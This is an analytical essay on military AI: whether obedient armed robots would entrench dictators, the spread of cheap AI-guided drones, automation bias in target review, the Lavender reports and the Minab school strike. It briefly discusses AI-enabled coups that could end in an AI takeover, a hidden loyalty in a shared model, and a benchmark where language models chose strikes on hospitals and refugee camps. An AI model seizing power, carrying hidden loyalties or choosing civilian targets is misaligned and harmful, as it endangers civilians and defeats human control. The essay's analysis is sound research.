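How much would rulers gain if no soldier could refuse? Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, provide the best evidence for an estimate. They examined 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which largely peaceful protesters demanded the end of a dictatorship or at least of the dictator, the police failed to contain them, and the ruler's survival came to depend on the army. Counting the outcomes in their list of cases gives the following:

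| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used large-scale violence on the protesters** | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| **Shifted its loyalty away from the ruler** | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| **Staged a coup** | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with a known result |

Soldiers' refusal to obey is a real but unreliable limit on rulers, since the army obeyed in nearly half the cases. In Beijing in 1989, there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined them, and the army killed hundreds of people. In East Germany the same year, the army stayed in its barracks. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles to take pictures with the crowd.

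Only 2 of the 21 rulers whose armies abandoned them were still in office a year later, compared with 7 of the 19 whose armies obeyed, for a total of 9 out of 40. If all 40 armies had obeyed, and rulers had stayed in office at the same rate as those 19, the total would have been about 15. That is a substantial gain for dictators, but most of them would still have lost office within a year.

The estimate is crude and could be too high or too low. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, which compares Egypt, Bahrain and Syria, argues that troops who receive benefits from a regime tend to stay loyal, and that even badly treated troops rarely defect if they expect the regime to survive. Armies may therefore have abandoned rulers who were going to fall anyway, and obedience would then have saved fewer of them than the estimate suggests. On the other hand, the list leaves out any ruler who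 never ordered a massacre because the army would obviously have refused.

Armed robots could also make human soldiers more obedient without replacing any of them. A ruler with a few hundred armed robots looks harder to overthrow, and soldiers who expect a ruler to survive have less reason to change sides.

Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) find that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to produce large-scale shifts of loyalty, although they describe the earlier evidence as limited and mixed. Soldiers find it harder to shoot at a crowd that stays peaceful, but an autonomous weapon would not have that difficulty.

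Most of the rulers who fell despite an obedient army lost the support of people inside their own regimes. In Poland in 1970, soldiers and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, and the party leader's colleagues then removed him. Croissant and colleagues cite data on dictators who lost power between 1950 and 2012, in which nonviolent mass protest removed only 7 per cent and coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third. A dictator has more to fear from generals and ministers than from privates who won't shoot. The largest effect of machines that reliably follow orders might therefore be to free a ruler from depending on the inner circle, an effect that the estimate of 15 survivors doesn't include. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that autocracies find military algorithms attractive because they don't trust their own people.

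### Who could still refuse

Robots still need people to repair and load them, update their software and, in many cases, pilot them. Severini expects people to move from fighting to this supporting work. Technicians could refuse to work for a ruler who turned the machines on the public, but their refusal would take effect slowly. The Chinese army cleared central Beijing in one night, and drones that are already armed and charged can fly for a night without mechanics. A strike by technicians would be a greater threat to a ruler who had to suppress the population for years.

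Suppliers could also refuse to cooperate, and Severini thinks firms will gain much of the leverage that citizens lose. A government could seize an uncooperative firm, but might then lose the engineers who made it valuable. That loss would matter more to a state at war with an advanced enemy than to a dictator facing unarmed crowds, because the dictator may manage well enough with older drones.

A plotter who relies on AI instead of human helpers has to trust it. One reader's comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that such a plotter can't easily use people to keep the AI under control while it seizes power. That ought to deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control of the AI. The commenter thought that coups of this kind would make an AI takeover more likely.

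Rival agencies may check one another. Many rulers keep parallel forces, such as a presidential guard alongside the army, so that no single commander can overthrow them. According to Dworschak's *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, earlier research found that splitting up the security forces makes defection more likely, because it causes grievances and makes soldiers harder to supervise, but the effect depends strongly on why the state split them. Machines would have no grievances, but separate agencies with separate systems could still block a coup by one of them, which is why *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the agencies all used the same model, a hidden loyalty in it could affect them all.

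This advice conflicts with the argument for integration, because a large command system gains its military advantage by connecting sensors and weapons that used to belong to separate organisations. Connecting them more thoroughly may help a state fight better abroad, but it also reduces the number of people a coup plotter has to win over.

The remaining possibility is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Thumfart argues that designers should build this restraint into military AI so that humans and machines can check each other. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey such orders, but Thumfart points out that people in authoritarian states have much less opportunity to do so. A machine that kept its restraint under any government would be better able to refuse than they are.

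It is hard to see who would ensure that a weapon built to refuse illegal orders stayed that way. A dictator can order the engineers to remove a restraint, or change the law so that the order is legal. Shooting demonstrators may be lawful under an emergency decree, and soldiers who refuse often have reasons unrelated to the law, such as a cousin in the crowd or a suspicion that the regime is about to fall. In a disputed election, a machine told to obey the lawful president would need a way to decide who that was, and its designers would have a large influence on the answer.

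Armed forces have their own reason to resist weapons that can refuse orders, since one that wrongly refused a lawful order could lose a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that if a weapon is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey, governments should ask whether to build it at all. A narrow rule might be more practical than a general instruction to obey the law. For example, armed drones could be designed not to operate over the country's own cities without codes from both a court and the legislature. Inspectors could test such a rule before the drones entered service, but the people who control the software updates could later change or remove it.

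## The view that AI spreads armed force to weaker states and armed groups

Horowitz's theory of adoption, which suggests that few states will run large AI command systems, also implies that weapons will spread widely if they are cheap and use mostly commercial parts. Horowitz is the best-known advocate of the view that accurate weapons now meet both conditions. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) use the term "precise mass" for cheap, accurate uncrewed weapons that armed forces can use in large numbers.

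Armed forces once had to choose between accuracy and numbers. In the Second World War, fewer than 20 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, so air forces dropped large numbers of them. In the late Cold War, the United States turned to guided weapons and the satellites and aircraft that find targets for them. Few countries could follow, because they needed several expensive technologies at once and people trained to combine them. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that commercial satellites, better manufacturing and advances in AI have removed much of this barrier. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used Iranian drones and their own copies to attack ships in the Red Sea. These attacks have cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

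Weaker sides have long tried to make a war too expensive for a stronger enemy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the method back to Algeria's fight against French rule in the 1950s. The Houthis used this method without having to defeat the US Navy. Cheap precision weapons let weaker sides use it from much further away.

### What AI adds to a cheap drone

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the radio link before the drone reaches its target. With onboard AI, the pilot picks a target and the software steers the drone to it even if the link fails. The pilot also needs less skill, because the software does the hardest part of the flying.

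*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit may then need one or two drones for a target instead of eight or nine, and soldiers can learn to use the system in 30 minutes to a day. The study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to overstate how well their products work. A strike could also count as a success if it landed within a reasonable distance of the target. But even half the reported improvement would be large.

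In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

Most of these drones fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's TFL-1, for example, can continue without its data link, but only after a person has chosen the target (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*).

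Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, controls some of its drones through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. An expert close to the group told C4ISRNET (2026) that these drones cost $300 to $400 each. They still need pilots, however. According to Israeli officials cited in Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026), the group's drone unit in southern Lebanon has 100 specialised operators.

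### What a successful strike costs

A drone's price is a poor guide to its value unless its chance of success is also known. If each drone costs *c* and a share *h* of them get through, the attacker pays *c*/*h* for each one that does. A $500 drone that succeeds one time in ten therefore costs $5,000 per success.

*DroneShield-AI* (2026) gives a price of $500 for commercial drones that have destroyed tanks in Ukraine. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn use a price of $35,000 for Iran's long-range Shahed drone and say that defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80 per cent of a barrage. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81% in December"* gives figures showing that Ukraine stopped 98 per cent of long-range drones in February 2025 but as few as 80 per cent that October.

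Ukraine's own long-range drones reach their targets at a similar rate. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, found that about 10 drones from a salvo of 100 to 150 reach a well-defended Russian target (reported in Euromaidan Press, 2025).

| Drone | Price | Share that gets through | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FPV drone, piloted throughout** | $500 | 10–20% | $2,500–5,000 |
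| **FPV drone with onboard AI, if the AI were free** | $500 | 70–80% | About $630–710 |
| **Shahed, defenders stop 98%** | $35,000 | 2% | $1.75 million |
| **Shahed, defenders stop 80%** | $35,000 | 20% | $175,000 |
| **Ukrainian drone against a well-defended Russian target** | $20,000–80,000 | About 7–10% | $200,000–1.2 million |

Onboard AI adds to the price of a drone, but it can still lower the cost of a successful strike. If it raises an FPV drone's success rate from 15 to 75 per cent, the midpoints of the two ranges, each successful strike costs less as long as the drone is less than five times as expensive as one without AI.

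The two Shahed rows show that the result depends heavily on the defence: when the share of drones stopped falls from 98 to 80 per cent, ten times as many get through for the same money. The last row is the least favourable to the attacker, at $1.2 million per successful drone. That is close to the price of an advanced American air-launched missile, which can cost up to $2 million, and RUSI found that the drones' small payloads often did damage that Russia could quickly repair.

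Defending against drones can cost more than launching them. If Iran launches 100 Shahed drones for $3.5 million and the defenders stop 80 of them with one interceptor each, 20 still arrive. The 80 interceptors cost $320 million if they are Patriot missiles at $4 million each, or $10 million if they are Coyotes at $125,000 each.

This popular comparison is incomplete because it omits the damage that the interceptor prevents, which is what matters to the defender. Firing a $4 million missile to save a $100 million radar is a good use of money. A shortage of missiles is harder to overcome than their cost. Horowitz and Kahn report that by 2 March 2026, within days of the start of the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles aimed at it. Lockheed built only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. Machine guns such as Bullfrog could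 be far cheaper if they work as advertised, but they can protect only what is close to them.

### Armed groups and their drones

ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in five years. According to Europa Press' *Cárteles, insurgentes y terroristas*, 58 of them first did so in the most recent year. The total counts a gang that used a drone once the same as Hezbollah, so the records of particular groups are more informative.

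Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, carried out fewer than 10 armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to ACLED data reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). In September 2026 JNIM claimed an ambush on Malian and Russian troops in which drones struck before fighters attacked on the ground. Poorer governments have been buying armed drones too, and Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger now have Turkish ones.

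The skill to use drones seems to be harder to get than the drones. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in northern Mali, says that Ukrainians trained some of its members in a 30-day course in 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*. Ukraine's government denies supporting armed groups there. Nobody has linked JNIM directly to this training, but it coordinated attacks with the Front in April 2026, and the two groups could have shared what they knew. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has so far spread from conflict zones.

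As far as the public record shows, nearly all armed groups' drones are remotely piloted. Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is much scarcer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten drones killed two soldiers in a single test near Bakhmut, where they were sent towards Russian lines with instructions to destroy everything they met. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) lists an attack by a drone with an experimental system that reportedly made its own targeting decisions, but the entry is partly AI-generated and is based on a news article. Neither case, nor the earlier one in Libya, involved an armed group fighting a government.

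Evidence may stay scarce even if use grows. A second article in Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. But armed groups like to publish footage of their successes, so one with such a weapon might well advertise it.

Some armed groups have also used AI as an adviser. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using commercial AI models since 2023 to plan operations, study failed attacks and learn about drones. Their accounts can't establish how the group would have done without AI. In Yemen, a cell used Anthropic's coding tool in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.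 The test flight appears to have failed. If these groups lack expertise, an AI adviser could help them sooner than an autonomous drone would.

### Whether drones have changed war

The best-known sceptics wrote about an earlier generation of drones. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) studies the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which aircraft and ground forces each try to spot the other without being spotted. It argues that drones don't end this contest. Enemies can shoot them down or hide from them, and flying them well takes costly equipment and trained operators.

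In an earlier paper on the same wars, Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) concluded that drones had not reduced the gap between stronger and weaker actors. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that drones had worked only for skilled, well-equipped forces fighting much weaker ones. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, found that neither side in Ukraine had a decisive advantage, partly because each quickly copied the other's commercial technology.

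The point about cost and training has held up worst. Turkey's TB2, the best-known drone of those earlier wars, is a large, expensive, reusable aircraft, whereas armies expect to lose the Shahed and FPV drones they launch. Onboard AI has also reduced the training that pilots need, at least in Ukraine.

The sceptics were right that defences would adapt. Ukraine's interception rate against Shahed-type drones fell to 80 per cent in 2025 but has since risen to nearly 90 per cent, according to The Cipher Brief. That would double the attacker's cost per successful strike from $175,000 to $350,000. Troops can also still hide from drones. Horowitz and colleagues describe Ukrainian troops moving supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees, because Russian drones have the most trouble seeing them in those conditions.

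Ukraine's gains in 2026 can support either side of the argument. Its forces retook 78 square miles in five days in February, largely because they used drones on a greater scale, according to Horowitz and colleagues. In May, analysts counted 130 intermediate-range drone strikes on Russian logistics vehicles, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that drones help only the stronger side. But Ukraine used the drones alongside a large army, and some of them came from the United States. Horowitz and Schwartz say that success still depends on combining different kinds of forces, so their view is closer to that of Calcara and colleagues than the talk of a new era suggests. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) goes further and argues that Western countries put too much faith in machines and too little in troop numbers.

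Iran had much less to combine its drones with. In the first week of its retaliation, drones made up about 71 per cent of recorded strikes on the Gulf states, according to Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*. The drones destroyed American radars, and a single drone attack killed six US service members. But they did not protect Iran. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the United States and Israel had "decimated" its military, although Iran could still do meaningful economic and physical damage. Cheap drones therefore narrowed the gap between Iran and its stronger enemies much more in attack than in defence.

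Strong states can also copy the weapons of weaker ones. The United States reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone, got its own version through procurement in 18 months and used it in the first wave of attacks on Iran. A country with more money and factories can in principle have more low-cost precision weapons than anyone else, so the advantage to weaker states may shrink as richer ones catch up.

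### The state's monopoly at home

A government can face a more dangerous neighbour and still control all armed force in its own territory. Wider access to drones weakens that control only if non-state groups become stronger relative to the army and police.

The Sahel is the clearest case of this spread. "In the past, the state always had the monopoly of the sky," the security adviser Niccola Milnes told Daily Sabah. Governments there relied on air power to protect bases, airfields and fuel depots that insurgents can now attack by drone for a few hundred dollars. Drones can make a road too dangerous for army convoys, but controlling a town takes people to collect taxes and settle disputes, and JNIM still sends fighters in behind its drones.

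Many of these states were losing control before the drones arrived. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *تكنولوجيا السلاح... في قبضة «الإرهاب»*, the Egyptian military expert Samir Ragheb attributes armed groups' gains in Mali and Burkina Faso to internal weakness as well as technology, and describes some of the region's armies as symbolic or busy with governing and coups. Lebanon's lack of a monopoly on force also long predates Hezbollah's FPV drones. According to The Insider, such drones were involved in more than half of the 33 incidents between March and July 2026 in which Israeli soldiers died or were wounded in southern Lebanon. These attacks make Israel's operations abroad more dangerous for its soldiers, but they don't threaten the Israeli state's monopoly on force at home.

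If drones did for ordinary people what Thumfart thinks muskets once did, they would also make it harder for a ruler to concentrate force. Myanmar is the best test of this so far. Groups fighting the army after its 2021 coup took an early lead in armed drones. ACLED's head of analysis, Andrea Carboni, says that the army then learned from them. It soon used drones against them, and it still has its air force. In Haiti, gangs learned from the government and its private contractors, and began using drones just after they did.

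AI could shift the balance further by reducing the need for scarce skills. An armed group that now needs a 30-day course and foreign instructors would need them less if it could buy guidance software that a fighter can learn in a day. Ukraine encrypts its software to stop Russia from copying it, which should also slow others. But Ukrainian engineers also build on open-source vision models, which armed groups can download.

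## Whether people who approve machine recommendations use their own judgement

Armed forces that use AI to propose targets generally say that a person approves each strike. How much this protects civilians depends on whether that person would notice a bad recommendation and reject it. Critics who think human control is becoming a formality expect people to miss bad recommendations because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. But psychologists have documented the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement. Several experiments have tested which tendency is stronger in military tasks, and the more recent ones used soldiers and officer cadets.

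### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports the largest experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They learned to do this from features such as wing and tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

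After most answers, participants received a suggestion from a supposed teammate and could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about a technology tend to overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

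These figures measure reliance rather than bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, and their wrong answers harmed nobody.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to find out whether future officers behave differently (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians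 18.2 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but testing made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did better in practice, answering 77 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the other group. They also took the survey three years later, when chatbots had made AI much more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but other differences between the groups could still have affected the results.

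The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 one would expect if none were excluded, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

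AI advice had no clear effect in an Australian experiment. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

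Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one set of clips, the cadets often shot a person who was holding only a camera, and correct labels did not reliably stop them. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate effect.

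*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports the experiment closest to real targeting work. They tested a replica of a military decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than from human intelligence officers. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

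These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine, but they don't show that soldiers would catch its mistakes in a war. The American and Australian participants could see the aircraft or the stranger for themselves, and the American experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An officer working through a list of names may have neither advantage. The Israeli experiment measured willingness to approve strikes, but a soldier who distrusts AI in general may still be unable to tell which of its targets are wrong. People may also take more care when they know researchers are studying them, as a reader noted in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

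### What language models propose

How hard recommendations are to review also depends on how often they are bad and in what way. The Pentagon has commissioned software that uses large language models to draft operations plans. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three general-purpose models choose targets without human review.

Each simulation began with an air crisis among six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country could take three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

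| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 (Meta)** | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| **GPT-4o (OpenAI)** | About a third | 1.50 |
| **Gemini 2.5 (Google)** | 16.7% | 0.90 |

The percentages refer to whole simulations rather than single decisions. If every country used all its actions, a simulation contained 252 (6 × 14 × 3), and Llama chose a civilian target in about 1.4 per cent of them. This rate varied little by region. All three models also struck targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations, about 15 to 17 times per simulation. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

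The benchmark shows that models can differ widely in the same situation, but the rates mean little outside the benchmark. Half the available options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. No officers played the same game, so there is no human rate for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

An officer who saw "strike the hospital" on a list of proposals would probably reject it, because the description reveals the problem. It is much harder to catch a proposal to strike a named militant who is actually a civilian. If only 1.4 per cent of proposals are unlawful, a reviewer will also see dozens of acceptable ones for every unlawful one, and may stop looking closely.

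### Air-defence crews in 2003 and 1988

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft. Human failures and an established practice of relying on the automated settings also contributed.

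The crew that fired at the Tornado had nothing to check the system against, unlike people in laboratory studies of automation bias, who can see the right answer but follow the machine instead. More sceptical operators might have held fire, but they would have been guessing, and if the target had been a real missile, it could have killed them. The practice of relying on the automated settings came from the organisation, so a test of individual operators would not have revealed it.

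Distrust of a machine can kill people too. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Bode counts the same disaster among those to which automation contributed. The two accounts are compatible, since a crew that doesn't understand a system well may trust or doubt it at the wrong moment.

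### What is known about Lavender

The most serious claims about hasty approval in a recent war concern Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. They come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary of the investigation (2024), the system marked up to 37,000 people. Before the war, the army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

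According to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or check why the system had chosen each person. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male. The sources also said that the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Ynetnews reports that they told Abraham this figure came from an intelligence unit's check of a random sample, and that the army then approved Lavender for extensive use.

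The army disputed this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the army also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the army's written procedure, which requires a trained analyst to identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. The NZ Herald reported that the army told The Washington Post its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

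The claim about 20 seconds is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests, because it is one officer's description of their own practice, not a measured average. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by The Washington Post and conclude that the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* gives more weight to the reports of hurried review and suggests that a mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce targets likely caused it.

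Both accounts could be partly true, because a procedure can require independent verification while a unit under pressure skips it. The army's approval records would help settle the matter.

Even if the source's account is accurate, it isn't clear evidence of automation bias, because someone in the army decided that checking only that the target was male was enough. An officer who does this will catch a woman the system has wrongly marked, but never a wrongly marked man. Someone also decided that 90 per cent accuracy was good enough. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

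Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same faulty data is likely to confirm any mistake in it.

### How many errors get through

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers approve every correct target and catch 80 of the wrong ones, 20 of the 920 resulting strikes, or about 2 per cent, would hit a wrong target. If they catch only 30, that rises to 70 of 970 strikes, or about 7 per cent.

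More accurate software could let more wrong targets through if it makes reviewers less careful. If the error rate across 1,000 recommendations fell from 10 to 5 per cent, but reviewers caught 30 per cent of errors instead of 80, 35 wrong targets would get through instead of 20. Some evidence suggests that people react this way. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

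The number of recommendations matters as much as the quality of review. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 targets a day. If 10 per cent of the system's targets were wrong and reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors, 365 wrong targets would still be approved in a year, more than three times the total number of targets found by the human-led process.

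Shereshevsky worries that software that finds far more lawful targets could lead to much greater destruction, even if reviewers made no mistakes. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have spared many because they could not find them all or had other reasons to hold back. Shereshevsky suggests stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on such software, or allowing those strikes only against high-value targets.

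### Training, delay and second review

Training has the best evidence behind it, although the evidence is indirect. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training, and the West Point cadets did better than the civilians. But the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

A short course might even do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it more than those with almost none. The survey didn't follow the same people as they learned, so this is only a reason for caution. The Australian cadets' indifference to correct labels suggests that warning people about errors isn't enough either. Soldiers probably need practice with recommendations that are sometimes wrong, and feedback on which ones they should have rejected. An army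 could test this by giving this training to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing how many errors each half catches.

Better explanations are a less certain remedy. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced aversion to the system, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* says they encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve good recommendations may do the same for bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, and that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. This is a reason to show officers the original photograph or intercept, so that they can judge it for themselves.

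These experiments give much weaker support for a forced delay, since none of them tested it separately. Horowitz and Kahn's participants relied more on advice in the harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both time pressure and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. Air-defence crews seldom have time for a delay. A delay could help in planned strikes, but only if officers have more to check than a name and a score, which may reveal no more in ten minutes than in 20 seconds.

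The case for an independent second review comes mainly from arithmetic, as none of these experiments tested it either. Of the 100 errors in the example, these would remain:

| | Each reviewer catches 80% | Each reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 20 | 70 |
| **Two independent reviewers** | 4 | 49 |
| **Two reviewers, the second always agreeing with the first** | 20 | 70 |

Israel's written procedure already involves two people, but the second review may add little if that person sees the first one's approval and relies on the same data. A second reviewer would be more useful if they used different sources and did not know what the software or the first reviewer had concluded. Even then, two careless reviewers would let through more than twice as many errors as one careful reviewer.

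All these remedies concern the people who approve targets. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that legal discussion of the duty to verify targets has also focused on human operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases. But commanders and engineers affect the result earlier, when they choose the data, the accuracy they will accept and the number of targets each officer must handle.

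An army needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch before it can judge any of these choices. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends continuous testing, records of flaws and user mistakes, and an officer in each unit responsible for the records and for reporting incidents. Airport security software adds images of fake weapons to real X-ray scans to test whether staff notice them. An army could similarly mix known errors into the recommendations and count how many its officers reject. It could do this in training, or in a live queue with safeguards that prevent any strike on the planted targets.

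## The Minab school strike and who has answered for it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, after every American reviewer missed an error in a target record. The strike came on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open. Researchers have since identified 157 of the dead, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) by Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths. They include 123 children aged 13 or under, 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll at between 157 and 168.

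Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports that after the first missile, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles, but officials who described the strike to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* spoke of two.

### How the error got through

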